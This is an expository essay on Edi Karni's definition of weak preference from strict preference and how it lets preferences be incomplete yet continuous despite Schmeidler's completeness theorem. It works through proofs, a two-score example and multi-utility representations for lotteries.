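# Karni on continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preference

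## What are weak and strict preference, and how is one defined from the other?

In the three-page note *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences* (2011), Edi Karni asked whether an agent can leave some pairs of options unranked and still have preferences that vary continuously. Decision theory usually assumes that agents can rank every pair, which is called completeness. Many theorists doubt this assumption, but a theorem in David Schmeidler's *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations* (1971) seemed to make their position hard to defend: on the spaces of options that economists mostly work with, preferences that are transitive and continuous in two ways must be complete. Karni answered that the theorem depends on how one relates "better than" to "at least as good as". Under a definition that Galaabaatar and Karni had introduced a year earlier,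 preferences can be incomplete and still be continuous in both ways.

### The terms and an example

Strict preference, written x ≻ y, means that the agent prefers x to y. It is asymmetric, so the agent never prefers both x to y and y to x. Weak preference, written x ≿ y, means that x is at least as good as y for the agent. The dispute is about exactly when weak preference holds. The agent is indifferent between two options when each is at least as good as the other, and the options are non-comparable when neither is. Weak preference is complete when there are no non-comparable pairs, and transitive when x ≿ y and y ≿ z together imply x ≿ z. Strict preference can be transitive in the same sense. A preorder is a transitive weak preference under which every option is at least as good as itself.

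Indifference and non-comparability are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent has no strict preference. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) gives the example of a patient choosing between two treatments. One is expected to bring 20 more years of life at 70 percent quality, the other 15 years at 90 percent. The patient may well be unable to say which is better. Suppose the first treatment then turns out to bring an extra month. A patient who was indifferent should now prefer it, so a patient who still cannot say which is better was not indifferent.

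The same thing happens with numbers. Let each option be a pair of scores for two things the agent cares about, and let x ≻ y when x is higher on both. Take A = (2, 1), B = (1, 2) and A-plus = (2.5, 1.5). Neither A nor B beats the other. A-plus beats A, but neither A-plus nor B beats the other, since A-plus is higher on the first score (2.5 against 1) and B is higher on the second (2 against 1.5). A-plus corresponds to the treatment with the extra month, since it clearly improves on A but still does not settle the comparison with B.

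### Starting from weak preference

Most authors start with weak preference and define strict preference as its asymmetric part, so x ≻ y when x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives convenience as the reason for this order. Giarlotta and Watson (2020) also define strict preference this way in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, including in their statement of Schmeidler's theorem.

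For any two options x and y, the agent is indifferent if both x ≿ y and y ≿ x hold, has a strict preference if only one holds, and finds the options non-comparable if neither holds. The link between weak and strict preference does not rule out the last case, so an agent's preferences can have gaps. In the example, x ≿ y could be defined to hold when x is higher on both scores or x and y are the same option. This relation is a preorder whose asymmetric part is the ≻ of the example, and it leaves A and B non-comparable, as it should.

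### Starting from strict preference

One can instead start from strict preference and define x ≿ y to mean that y ≻ x fails. This negation definition sounds harmless, probably because it is correct for numbers, where x is at least as great as y if y is not greater than x.

Defining x ≿ y as the absence of y ≻ x makes weak preference complete, meaning that it holds in at least one direction between any two options. Since strict preference is asymmetric, at least one of x ≻ y and y ≻ x fails for any x and y. If y ≻ x fails, then x ≿ y by definition, and if x ≻ y fails, then y ≿ x. In the example, neither A nor B is strictly preferred to the other, so each counts as at least as good as the other, and the agent counts as indifferent between them. The patient who could not choose between the treatments would likewise count as finding them equally good.

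The gap reappears, though, as a failure of transitivity. The agent does not strictly prefer B to A, so A ≿ B. Nor does the agent strictly prefer A-plus to B, so B ≿ A-plus. Transitivity would then require A ≿ A-plus, which is false because the agent strictly prefers A-plus to A. An agent with orderly strict preferences therefore has weak preferences that violate one of the most widely accepted conditions of rationality, only because of how weak preference is defined.

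In general, the negation definition gives a transitive weak preference exactly when strict preference is negatively transitive, meaning that if x does not beat y, and y does not beat z, then x does not beat z. The example violates this condition because A-plus does not beat B, and B does not beat A, but A-plus beats A. In *Complete Irreflexive Preferences*, Gay and Modica (1988) define completeness directly for strict preference. They call a strict preference complete when any two options that it leaves unranked have the same options above them and the same options below them. They proved that, for preferences without cycles, this is equivalent to negative transitivity. A and B are unranked, but A-plus is above A and not above B, so the strict preferences are incomplete however one defines "at least as good as".

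Inconsistent terminology makes these definitions harder to follow. *Internal structure and analytical representation of preference relations* (2023) uses "indifference" for a relation that need not be transitive, and "equipotency" for a finer relation that is always transitive. The two coincide exactly when strict preference is negatively transitive. Karni and Vierø call the agent "indecisive" between two options when neither is strictly preferred to the other, and reserve "indifference" for a narrower case.

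Accounts of Karni's own result also mix up the two links. According to Karni and Vierø, the 2011 note showed that Schmeidler's "puzzling result" comes from defining weak preference as the negation of strict preference. That does not fit the theorem as Giarlotta and Watson state it, where strict preference is the asymmetric part of a given preorder. Under the negation definition, completeness follows directly from the asymmetry of strict preference, so no further theorem would be needed to prove it.

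### Which of the two is more basic?

Textbook theory standardly treats weak and strict preference as interchangeable starting points, because strict preference is asymmetric and negatively transitive if and only if weak preference is complete and transitive. Rechenauer (2008), in *On the non-equivalence of weak and strict preference*, objected that the usual proof links the two relations by a definition that already implies that weak preference is complete. If that definition is weakened so that it no longer implies completeness, the two starting points are no longer equivalent.

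Strict preference, taken as the asymmetric part of weak preference, can be negatively transitive even when weak preference is incomplete. Suppose an agent puts p and q above r and cannot compare p with q. Strict preference is then asymmetric, and it is negatively transitive because p and q stand in the same relation to everything else, yet weak preference is incomplete. A complete and transitive weak preference, however, always has a negatively transitive asymmetric part. Droganova and Iliev (2013), in *On the Preference Relations with Negatively Transitive Asymmetric Part. I*, characterized all such cases. In each, the options fall into levels. Options on different levels are strictly ranked, and a single level may hold several groups of options, with indifference inside each group and non-comparability between the groups.

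Rechenauer took the breakdown as a reason to treat weak preference as the more fundamental relation. In the case of p, q and r, a second agent who is indifferent between p and q would have exactly the same strict preferences as the first, so anyone who knows only the strict preferences cannot tell the two agents apart. Karni and Vierø still start from strict preference because, they argue, it has a clear meaning in terms of choice and weak preference does not. Their position looks stronger when there are more options. In the plane of scores, strict preferences show that A and B are not equally good, because A-plus is strictly preferred to one and not the other. This information is lost under the negation definition, which classifies the agent as indifferent.

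### Why allow for gaps at all?

A definition that leaves no room for gaps in preference would do little harm if rational agents had no such gaps. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He thought that all the axioms describe real people inaccurately, but that completeness, unlike the others, is hard to accept even as a standard for how people should be. Some comparisons are so hypothetical that the agent will never face them, and may feel unable to reach an honest verdict. Others are too complex for intuition, and the agent might prefer to make no decision. Sometimes the agent has only rough preferences. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea, prefer the gamble once the odds are reversed, and be unwilling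 to name the exact odds at which the preference switches. Aumann asked whether it is rational to force a decision in such cases.

Having to pick A or B does not create a judgement that one of them is at least as good as the other. In the much later *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2010), Schmeidler, Itzhak Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci accepted that the preferences one can solidly justify are often incomplete, and that decisions eventually have to be made. Their model therefore has two preference relations instead of one, which seems a fair way to treat the matter.

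### Contour sets and connected spaces

Continuity concerns how small changes in an option affect its place in the ranking. For a given option x, the strict upper contour set contains everything the agent strictly prefers to x, and the strict lower contour set contains everything the agent strictly prefers x to. The weak contour sets are defined the same way, with weak preference ("at least as good as") in place of strict preference.

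A set is open if any small enough step from any of its members stays inside the set. It is closed if it includes its own edge, so that any point its members come arbitrarily close to is also in the set. A set is closed exactly when everything outside it forms an open set, and many sets are neither open nor closed.

Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, call preferences continuous when the weak contour sets are closed and the strict ones are open. Openness of the strict sets means that if y is strictly preferred to x, so is anything close enough to y. Closedness of the weak sets means that if a sequence of options, each at least as good as x, approaches y, then y is also at least as good as x. Both conditions sound reasonable, and neither refers to completeness.

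A vertical and a horizontal line through B, at (1, 2), divide the plane into four quarters. The options that beat B fill the upper right quarter, and the options that B beats fill the lower left. Both quarters exclude the lines, so they are open. Everything else, including the lines, is unranked against B. A and A-plus both lie in the lower right quarter, well clear of the lines.

The weak contour sets depend on how weak preference is defined. The table compares three definitions. In the first two, strict preference is the asymmetric part of the weak preference described. The third is the negation definition.

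| x ≿ y when | Weak contour sets closed? | Strict contour sets open? | Complete? | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is at least as high on both scores | yes | no | no | yes |
| x is higher on both scores, or identical to y | no | yes | no | yes |
| y is not higher on both scores | yes | yes | yes | no |

The point (1, 3), directly above B, accounts for the failures of continuity in the first two rows. In the first row, (1, 3) is strictly better than B, but lowering its first score by any amount, as in (0.99, 3), makes it no longer strictly better, so the strict upper contour set is not open. (This row also changes the agent's strict preferences, since a higher score on one count is now enough for strict preference if the other score is equal.) In the second row, the options (1.1, 3), (1.01, 3), (1.001, 3) and so on are all strictly better than B, but the point they approach, (1, 3),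 is not even at least as good as B, so the weak upper contour set is not closed.

In the third row, the two forms of continuity are equivalent. The options at least as good as B are all those that B does not beat, so they form a closed set exactly when the options B does beat form an open one. Gerasimou (2013), in *On continuity of incomplete preferences*, notes that closed weak contour sets and open strict ones are equivalent conditions whenever preferences are complete. We have to choose between them only when preferences are incomplete.

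Schmeidler's theorem implies that the trouble in the first two rows is not specific to the example, provided that the space of options is connected. A space is connected when one cannot split it into two non-empty open parts with no point in common. The plane is connected, and so is the set of all lotteries over a fixed finite list of prizes. Two separate islands are not connected, because each island is an open part on its own. A menu of just A, B and A-plus is not connected either, because with no other options nearby, every set of them is both open and closed. If an agent faces only that menu, and one option is at least as good as another for the agent only when it is strictly preferred or is the same option, then the agent's preferences are transitive, continuous in both ways and incomplete.

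## Why does continuity force preferences to be complete?

If an agent who compares options by two scores leaves A and B uncompared, the agent's weak contour sets can all be closed or the strict ones can all be open, but not both. Schmeidler proved this for every connected space. As Giarlotta and Watson state the theorem, a preorder on a connected space is complete if it contains at least one strict preference, all its weak contour sets are closed and all its strict contour sets are open. Strict preference here is the asymmetric part of weak preference.

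The theorem requires at least one strict preference. Suppose an agent in the plane of scores regards each option as at least as good as itself and nothing else. The weak contour sets are single points, which are closed, and the strict contour sets are empty, and therefore open. The agent's preferences are continuous in both senses, but the agent cannot compare any two different options. If the agent strictly prefers even one option to another, continuity in both senses forces the preferences to be complete.

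### A walk from one option to another

The clash between the two kinds of continuity is easiest to see along a straight line. The option T = (3, 3) is strictly better than both A = (2, 1) and B = (1, 2). On the line from T to A, the options near T are also strictly better than both, but A is not, since it is not strictly better than itself. The change comes halfway, at D = (2.5, 2), which is still higher than A on both scores but only ties with B on the second.

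If strict contour sets are open, D cannot be strictly better than B, because options just past D, such as (2.49, 1.98), are not. If weak contour sets are closed, D must be at least as good as B, because the options just before D are, and they come arbitrarily close to it. When strict preference is the asymmetric part of weak preference, these two results imply that B is also at least as good as D. Since D is strictly better than A, B is at least as good as A by transitivity, so the agent can compare A and B after all.

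The argument depends on a rule we will call the reversal rule: if x is at least as good as y but not strictly better, then y is also at least as good as x. This follows directly from defining strict preference as the asymmetric part of weak preference. Karni's definition of weak preference drops the rule, which matters wherever the proof relies on it.

### The proof

The walk assumed that some option lies above both A and B, and that the space has straight lines in it. The general proof drops both assumptions and uses the fact that in a connected space only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. Any other such set and everything outside it would split the space into two open parts.

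**Step 1.** Let x ≻ y, and let M be the set of options that are better than y or worse than x. M is the same whether "better" and "worse" are read strictly or weakly. Every option in M on the strict reading is also in M on the weak one. For the converse, suppose that some z is in M only on the weak reading, so that neither z ≻ y nor x ≻ z. There are two cases.

- If z ≿ y, then y ≿ z (reversal rule). Since x ≿ y, transitivity gives x ≿ z, and because x ≻ z fails, z ≿ x (reversal rule).
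- If x ≿ z, then z ≿ x (reversal rule). Since x ≿ y, transitivity gives z ≿ y, and because z ≻ y fails, y ≿ z (reversal rule).

Either way y ≿ z and z ≿ x, so y ≿ x, which contradicts x ≻ y.

M is open because the strict reading makes it a union of two open sets, and closed because the weak reading makes it a union of two closed sets. It is also nonempty, since it contains x, so it must be the whole space. Therefore, whenever x ≻ y, every option is strictly better than y or strictly worse than x.

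This is negative transitivity in another form which, as the example of p, q and r showed, does not yet amount to completeness.

**Step 2.** Suppose that v and w are non-comparable. By assumption there is some strict preference, say s ≻ t, so by Step 1 either v ≻ t or s ≻ v. Take the case v ≻ t. Applying Step 1 to this preference gives w ≻ t or v ≻ w. Since v and w are non-comparable, v ≻ w is impossible, so t is strictly worse than both v and w.

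Let L be the set of options below both v and w. Again, L is the same set whether "below" is read strictly or weakly. Suppose z were weakly below both but not strictly below v. Then z ≿ v by the reversal rule, and w ≿ z would give w ≿ v, but v and w are non-comparable. The same argument works with v and w exchanged. So L is an intersection of two open sets on the strict reading and of two closed sets on the weak reading, which makes it both open and closed. But L contains t and not v, so it is neither empty nor the whole space, and a connected space has no open and closed set like that. If s ≻ v instead, the same reasoning applies to the options above both. So the agent has no non-comparable pairs.

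In the plane of scores, the proof fails at Step 1. Since A-plus = (2.5, 1.5) beats A, consider the set of options that are better than A or worse than A-plus. They fill two overlapping quarters of the plane, and B lies outside them. If a higher score on one count and a tie on the other is enough for a strict preference, the set includes its edge, so it is closed but not open. It is open but not closed if the agent requires a higher score on both counts. In neither case is the set both open and closed, so it need not fill the plane.

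Giarlotta and Watson also showed that one need not decide in advance which options are close to which. Every preorder determines its own notion of closeness, the topology with the fewest open sets that makes the strict contour sets open and the weak ones closed. If the space is connected in this topology and the agent has at least one strict preference, the preorder is complete. So if such an agent's preferences are incomplete, any topology that makes them continuous in both ways also divides the space into separate pieces.

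Khan and Uyanık proved a converse for transitive relations that need not rank an option as at least as good as itself. If both kinds of continuity and one strict preference are enough to make every such relation on a space complete, then the space is connected. On two separate islands, for example, an agent could meet these conditions and still have incomplete preferences by ranking the options on one island by height, finding all those on the other equally good, and making no comparisons between the islands.

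### Lotteries

Much of decision theory concerns lotteries, where authors often state continuity in terms of probabilities alone. The lottery αp + (1 − α)r yields p with probability α and r otherwise. In *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, Dubra (2010) considered preorders on the lotteries over a finite list of prizes. Each preorder contains at least one strict preference and satisfies independence, which means that mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison never changes it. Formally, p ≿ q holds exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r, for every r and every α strictly between 0 and 1. Dubra considered two continuity conditions.

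- **Archimedean condition:** if p ≻ q, then for every r there is some α strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q. A small enough chance of r, however bad r may be, does not overturn the preference.
- **Herstein-Milnor continuity:** for all p, q and r, the set of α between 0 and 1 for which αp + (1 − α)q ≿ r is closed. If mixtures that are at least as good as r approach some final mixture, that one is at least as good as r too.

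Dubra proved that any two of the Archimedean condition, Herstein-Milnor continuity and completeness imply the third. The implication from the two continuity conditions to completeness was new. Given independence, Herstein-Milnor continuity makes the weak contour sets closed and the Archimedean condition makes the strict ones open, so completeness follows from Schmeidler's theorem.

The proof relies on the number of prizes being finite. A strict preference still holds after a small enough step in any one direction, so with finitely many directions, the smallest of these steps works for all of them. With infinitely many directions, the steps could shrink towards zero, leaving no single step size that works for all. McCarthy and Mikkola's *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (2017) removes this restriction with a purely algebraic proof that covers any set of options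 closed under mixing, in any number of dimensions.

McCarthy and Mikkola also consider a slightly weaker Archimedean condition, which applies only when r is worse than q, and not when r is merely non-comparable with q. Two options can then be non-comparable, but only if no option is better than both and none is worse than both. In the plane, for instance, the agent might compare two options only when their second scores are equal, and then rank them by their first scores. They regard this limit as very restrictive, because someone who struggles to compare two alternatives can usually imagine a third that is better than both. The patient choosing between two treatments would surely prefer 25 years in full health to either.

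### Why the theorem seems puzzling

Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022) call the theorem puzzling in *David Schmeidler’s contributions to decision theory*, a survey of his work written after his death. Taken alone, continuity is a technical condition that no behaviour could refute, because a record of choices is always finite and continuity concerns what happens in the limit. Yet in this theorem it has consequences that behaviour could refute.

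Once transitivity is assumed, observed choices can conflict with completeness. Suppose a patient swaps one treatment for another exactly when the patient considers the new one strictly better. Holding A, the patient refuses B but accepts A-plus. Holding B, the patient refuses A-plus. No complete and transitive weak preference fits these three choices. By the theorem, the choices also rule out the combination of transitivity and both kinds of continuity on a connected space.

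Schmeidler was aware of the oddity. He wrote, in a passage that Khan and Uyanık quote, that conditions on the order of options have an intuitive meaning in the behavioural sciences, but that theorists assume topological conditions, which have no such meaning, only so that they can use certain mathematical tools.

Khan and Uyanık also quote the decision theorist Wakker, who held that one should judge such conditions together rather than one at a time. In their own example, someone choosing among the non-negative numbers picks 1 over 0, 2 over 1, and 0 over 2. If this person is never indifferent between different numbers, these three choices refute continuity, since continuous preferences of that kind on a connected space have to be transitive. This makes the result somewhat less mysterious, because several assumptions can easily have a testable consequence that none of them has alone. But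 continuity is still not harmless, since a theorist who adds both conditions for convenience has ruled out incomplete preferences, perhaps without meaning to.

### Giving up one kind of continuity

An agent with incomplete preferences on a connected space can still satisfy either kind of continuity. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) kept the weak contour sets closed and let the strict ones fail to be open. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, describes their result, which replaces the single utility function of standard theory with a set U of them. Writing E(p, u) for the expected utility of lottery p according to the function u, the representation is:

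p ≿ q exactly when, for all u in U, E(p, u) ≥ E(q, u).

So p is strictly better than q when no function in U ranks q higher and at least one ranks p higher. In the two-score example, U has one function for each score, so (1, 3) is strictly better than B = (1, 2). Schmeidler later used a closed but incomplete preference as one of the two relations in *Objective and Subjective Rationality*.

The drawback is what Gerasimou called fragility, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the options can turn some strict preferences, such as the one for (1, 3) over B, into non-comparability. Khan and Uyanık report Gerasimou's view that this casts doubt on whether the original strict preference was sound.

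The alternative is to keep the strict contour sets open and stop requiring the weak ones to be closed. Bewley did this for choice under uncertainty in *Knightian Decision Theory*. His agent has a set of probabilities and strictly prefers one option to another when the first has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. If the two scores are payoffs in rain and in sunshine, and the agent considers every probability of rain possible, including 0 and 1, then one option is strictly better than another exactly when it is higher on both scores.

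Evren did the same for lotteries, with a set of utility functions instead of probabilities. (Khan and Uyanık list Evren among those who drop open strict sets, but Evren's axioms explicitly require them.) Writing ∼ for indifference, the representation is:

p ≻ q exactly when, for all u in U, E(p, u) > E(q, u);

p ∼ q exactly when, for all u in U, E(p, u) = E(q, u).

The set U must also be compact, as every finite set of functions is. Evren replaces the assumption that weak contour sets are closed with a weaker one. If lotteries strictly better than q and lotteries strictly worse than q both come arbitrarily close to p, the agent is indifferent between p and q.

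With one function for each score, (1, 3) is now non-comparable with B, even though it is higher than B on one score and equal on the other. Evren admits that this is a disadvantage if the theory is meant as a guide to how people should choose. Khan and Uyanık call such preferences flimsy, meaning that some non-comparable options become comparable after an arbitrarily small change.

Evren's approach gives a simpler account of choice. From a convex set of lotteries, meaning one that contains all mixtures of its members, the agent may choose any lottery to which they don't strictly prefer another member. If U is also convex, these are exactly the lotteries that maximize expected utility for some function in U. With the representation of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, maximizing a single function can select a lottery even though the agent strictly prefers another. For example, (1, 2) and (1, 3) tie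 on the first score, so maximizing that score alone may select (1, 2), although the agent strictly prefers (1, 3). Evren used Schmeidler's theorem to show that no compact U avoids this problem for Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's kind of preferences, unless the preferences are complete or contain no strict preference.

McCarthy and Mikkola find the open and closed conditions about equally plausible in the abstract, so the choice between them has to depend on what the preferences are about. When the scores are exact, it is hard to deny that (1, 3) is better than (1, 2), which favours closed weak sets. When they are rough estimates, a tie on the first score may hide a small disadvantage, so it makes more sense to reserve strict preference for cases where a small error would not change the ranking. Both choices keep the reversal rule, and McCarthy and Mikkola mention that another possible response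 is to link weak and strict preference differently.

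## How does Karni's definition allow preferences that are continuous but incomplete?

Karni gives up the reversal rule by defining weak preference from strict preference in a new way. Strict preference comes first, and it need only be transitive and never rank an option above itself. Weak preference, written ≿' to keep it apart from the earlier versions, has this definition:

x ≿' y exactly when every option strictly preferred to x is also strictly preferred to y.

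Under Karni's definition, x is at least as good as y if everything strictly preferred to x is also strictly preferred to y. Karni claimed that this definition reconciles incompleteness with continuity, separates indifference from non-comparability, and agrees with the customary definitions when preferences are complete. Short arguments are enough to check these claims.

### Basic properties

The relation ≿' is a preorder, like the weak preference in Schmeidler's theorem. It is reflexive because x ≿' x only requires that every option strictly preferred to x be strictly preferred to x. It is also transitive. If x ≿' y and y ≿' z, then every option strictly preferred to x is strictly preferred to y, and therefore to z, so x ≿' z.

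If x ≻ y, then anything that beats x also beats y by transitivity, so x ≿' y. But y ≿' x fails, because it would require x, which beats y, to beat itself. Every strict preference therefore belongs to the asymmetric part of ≿'. The asymmetric part may also contain pairs that the agent does not strictly rank, and Karni's definition depends on these extra pairs to avoid the conclusion of Schmeidler's theorem.

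Karni's definition is at least as demanding as the negation definition, which requires only that y does not beat x. If x ≿' y, any option that beats x must also beat y, so y cannot beat x without beating itself. The two definitions coincide when strict preference is negatively transitive. To see this, suppose that y does not beat x but some z does. If z did not beat y, negative transitivity would imply that z does not beat x, a contradiction. So every z that beats x also beats y, which means that x ≿' y. The definitions coincide only in this case, because ≿' is always transitive, while the relation given by the negation definition is transitive only when strict preference is negatively transitive.

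≿' can be complete even when strict preference is not negatively transitive. Suppose the options are numbers and the agent prefers x to y only when x is more than 1 higher, perhaps because it can't perceive smaller differences. The agent has no strict preference between 5.5 and 5. But it prefers to 5 anything it prefers to 5.5, and it also prefers 6.2 to 5 but not to 5.5. So 5.5 ≿' 5, but not 5 ≿' 5.5. Here ≿' is the ordinary "at least as great as" and ranks every pair, although the agent's strict preferences leave many pairs unranked. The negation definition would make the agent indifferent between 5.5 and 5.

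Two options x and y are indifferent under ≿' when exactly the same options beat both. They are non-comparable when something beats x but not y, and something else beats y but not x. The two treatments the patient could not choose between are non-comparable in this sense. The first treatment with an extra month beats the first treatment but not the second, and presumably the second with an extra month beats the second but not the first. Karni's definition includes the test used in that example to distinguish indifference from non-comparability.

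### The two scores again

In the plane of scores, x ≻ y means that x is higher than y on both scores. Then x ≿' y means that x is at least as high as y on both. If x is at least as high on both, any option higher than x on both is also higher than y on both, so x ≿' y holds. If x is lower than y on the first score, some option has a first score between theirs and a second score higher than x's. That option is preferred to x but not to y, so x ≿' y fails. The same argument applies to the second score.

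A = (2, 1) and B = (1, 2) remain non-comparable because (2.1, 1.1) is strictly preferred to A but not to B, and (1.1, 2.1) is strictly preferred to B but not to A. The options weakly preferred to B form a closed set, the quarter of the plane above and to the right of B, including its edges. The options strictly preferred to B form an open set, the same quarter without its edges. The corresponding sets below B are likewise closed and open. The agent's preferences are therefore transitive, continuous in both ways and incomplete, on a connected space.

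Karni's link pairs the weak preference of the first definition ("at least as high on both") with the strict preference of the second ("higher on both"). This allows preferences that are continuous but incomplete, which none of the three definitions compared earlier did. The table shows how different options relate to B under Karni's link.

| Option x | x ≻ B? | x ≿' B? | B ≿' x? | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
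| (1.5, 3) | yes | yes | no | strict preference for x |
| (1, 3) | no | yes | no | x at least as good, but not strictly preferred |
| (1, 2), which is B itself | no | yes | yes | indifference |
| (2, 1), which is A | no | no | no | non-comparable |

The option (1, 3) is at least as good as B, and B is not at least as good as (1, 3), yet the agent does not strictly prefer (1, 3) to B. This cannot happen under the usual definition. Karni and Vierø call any two options "noncomparable" if they are neither indifferent nor strictly ranked, which would put (1, 3) and A in the same class. Keeping them apart makes it easier to see what ≿' adds.

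### Where Schmeidler's proof stops

Step 1 of Schmeidler's proof requires M, the set of options better than y or worse than x, to be the same set whether "better" and "worse" are read strictly or weakly. Let x = (3, 3) and y = (1, 1). The option (4, 1) is weakly preferred to y, since it is higher on the first score and ties on the second, so it belongs to M on the weak reading. It does not belong to M on the strict reading, because the tie means it is not strictly preferred to y, and x is not strictly preferred to it, as 4 is more than 3. Schmeidler's proof rules out such options with the reversal rule. Since (4, 1) is weakly but not strictly preferred to y, the rule requires y to be weakly preferred to (4, 1). Under ≿' it is not, because y has the lower first score. The strict set is open and the weak set is closed, but they are different sets, so neither has to contain every option in the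 plane. For example, (4, 0) is in neither.

The walk from T = (3, 3) to A stops for the same reason. At D = (2.5, 2), the agent still weakly prefers D to B but no longer strictly prefers it. Without the reversal rule, this does not imply that B is at least as good as D, so the agent never has to compare B with A.

Schmeidler's theorem concerns a preorder and its own asymmetric part, so this is not a counterexample to it. In the plane, the asymmetric part of ≿' is "at least as high on both scores and higher on one", and we saw that its contour sets are not open. Giarlotta and Watson accordingly describe Karni's result as one about "nonstandard notions" of preference.

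Schmeidler's theorem shows that the mismatch is unavoidable. Suppose that ≿' is incomplete and has closed contour sets, on a connected space where the agent has at least one strict preference. Then the contour sets of the asymmetric part of ≿' cannot all be open. If the contour sets of ≻ are all open, ≻ cannot be that asymmetric part. So there must be options like (1, 3) and B, where one is at least as good as the other, but not vice versa, and yet is not strictly preferred.

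Such pairs are also where the preferences are sensitive to small changes. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, extended the earlier results on fragile and flimsy preferences to lotteries and similar options. They proved that an incomplete preorder is fragile if it violates the Archimedean condition and, under mild further assumptions, flimsy if it violates the closedness condition. They added that the second result does not strictly apply to models that start from strict preference, including Galaabaatar and Karni's, but they expected that both notions could be adapted to such models.

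In the plane, Karni's pair of relations has neither defect. A strict preference survives any small enough change because the strict contour sets are open, and non-comparability survives because the weak ones are closed. Only the pairs in between are unstable. Raising the first score of (1, 3) to 1.01 produces a strict preference over B, and lowering it to 0.99 makes the two non-comparable. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the attitude in between makes sense. In ordinary speech, if x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x, then x is better. An agent who follows Karni has to deny this or say that ≻ means more than being better, such as being better by a margin that small errors cannot remove.

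### Does closedness need a separate assumption?

In their survey of Schmeidler's work, Karni and colleagues say that ≻ "may be incomplete even if" its own contour sets are open and those of ≿' are closed. They state openness and closedness as two conditions, and the two-score example is enough to prove that a preference can meet both and still be incomplete. Whether open strict contour sets guarantee closed weak ones is a separate question.

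For each option z, the options that z beats form an open set. This guarantees half of the continuity of weak preference, namely that the set of options weakly preferred to y is closed. If x ≿' y fails, some z beats x but not y. The options not weakly preferred to y are therefore all those beaten by at least one z that does not beat y. They form a union of open sets, which is open, so its complement, the set of options weakly preferred to y, is closed.

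The set of options to which x is weakly preferred, however, need not be closed. It contains exactly the options beaten by everything that beats x, so it is an intersection of open sets, possibly infinitely many. An example that Galaabaatar and colleagues use to illustrate flimsiness shows how closedness can fail. The options are the numbers from 0 to 3. The agent strictly prefers every number above 2 to every number below 1, and has no other strict preferences. All the strict contour sets are open within this space. But 0.5 is weakly preferred to exactly the numbers below 1, and this set is not closed because it contains numbers arbitrarily close to 1 but not 1 itself. The number 1 is excluded because 3 beats 0.5 but nothing beats 1.

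In general, closedness of the lower sets is an additional requirement, but for lotteries it follows from the other axioms. Evren gives this as the motivation for Galaabaatar and Karni's approach, in which they assume that strict preference is open and obtain from it a weak preference that is closed.

### Lotteries

Galaabaatar and Karni (2012), in *Expected multi-utility representations*, described such preferences by a set U of utility functions. Their strict preference is transitive, never ranks a lottery above itself, and satisfies independence and an Archimedean condition. They also assume that there is a best lottery, strictly preferred to all others, and a worst one, to which the agent strictly prefers all others. Writing E(p, u) for the expected utility of p as before, the representation is:

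p ≻ q exactly when, for all u in U, E(p, u) > E(q, u);

p ≿' q exactly when, for all u in U, E(p, u) ≥ E(q, u).

The first line agrees with Evren's representation of strict preference, and the second has the form of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's representation of weak preference. In those theories an agent has one or the other, but under Karni's definition the same set of functions gives both.

Aumann's example of someone choosing between a cup of cocoa and a gamble on coffee or tea shows how the two lines work together. Suppose U contains two functions that both assign 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, but one assigns 0.4 to cocoa and the other 0.6. A gamble with probability r of tea has expected utility r under both. The agent strictly prefers the gamble to cocoa when r is above 0.6, and cocoa to the gamble when r is below 0.4. Between these values, the two are non-comparable. At 0.6, the gamble ties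 with cocoa under one function and does better under the other, so it is weakly but not strictly preferred. At 0.4, cocoa is weakly but not strictly preferred to the gamble.

Given the first line, the second follows from the definition of ≿'. If every function ranks p at least as high as q, then any lottery that beats p under every function also beats q under every function, so p ≿' q. Conversely, suppose some function u ranks p below q. Then p is not the best lottery, so by independence, mixing a small chance of the best lottery into p gives a lottery that beats p. If the chance is small enough, u still ranks the mixture below q. The mixture then beats p but not q, so p ≿' q fails.

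The second line also shows why the weak contour sets are closed. Expected utility varies continuously with the probabilities, so if each lottery in a sequence has at least as much expected utility as q under every function, the lottery that the sequence approaches does too.

*Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) applies the same approach to uncertain events, where an agent may have incomplete beliefs as well as incomplete tastes. The representation then contains a set of probabilities in addition to the utility functions.

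### Options that nothing beats

The argument for the second line uses the best lottery, and Evren pointed out that the original definition can go badly wrong without it. If nothing beats x, then the condition that whatever beats x also beats y holds vacuously, so x counts as at least as good as every option.

Suppose that neither score can exceed 1. Nothing beats (1, 0.2), since no option has a first score above 1. So (1, 0.2) is weakly preferred to every option, including (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9), although it is only slightly higher than (0.9, 0.9) on the first score and far lower on the second. But (0.99, 0.2) is not weakly preferred to (0.9, 0.9), because (0.995, 0.5) beats the former and not the latter. Raising the first score from 0.99 to 1 thus turns an option that is not comparable to (0.9, 0.9) into one that is at least as good as everything. Continuity does not rule out this jump, because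 a closed set can contain a point that has points outside the set arbitrarily close to it. In this example, all the contour sets of ≿' are closed and those of ≻ are open.

The problem affects ordinary cases of indecision. Evren's example is an agent with two utility functions that are highest at different lotteries. Suppose one function ranks tea first and the other ranks cocoa first. No lottery over the available drinks is better under both functions than getting tea for sure, and none is better under both than getting cocoa for sure. Since nothing is strictly preferred to either drink, Karni's definition treats the agent's indecision between the two most attractive prizes as indifference. The negation definition was criticized for the same mistake.

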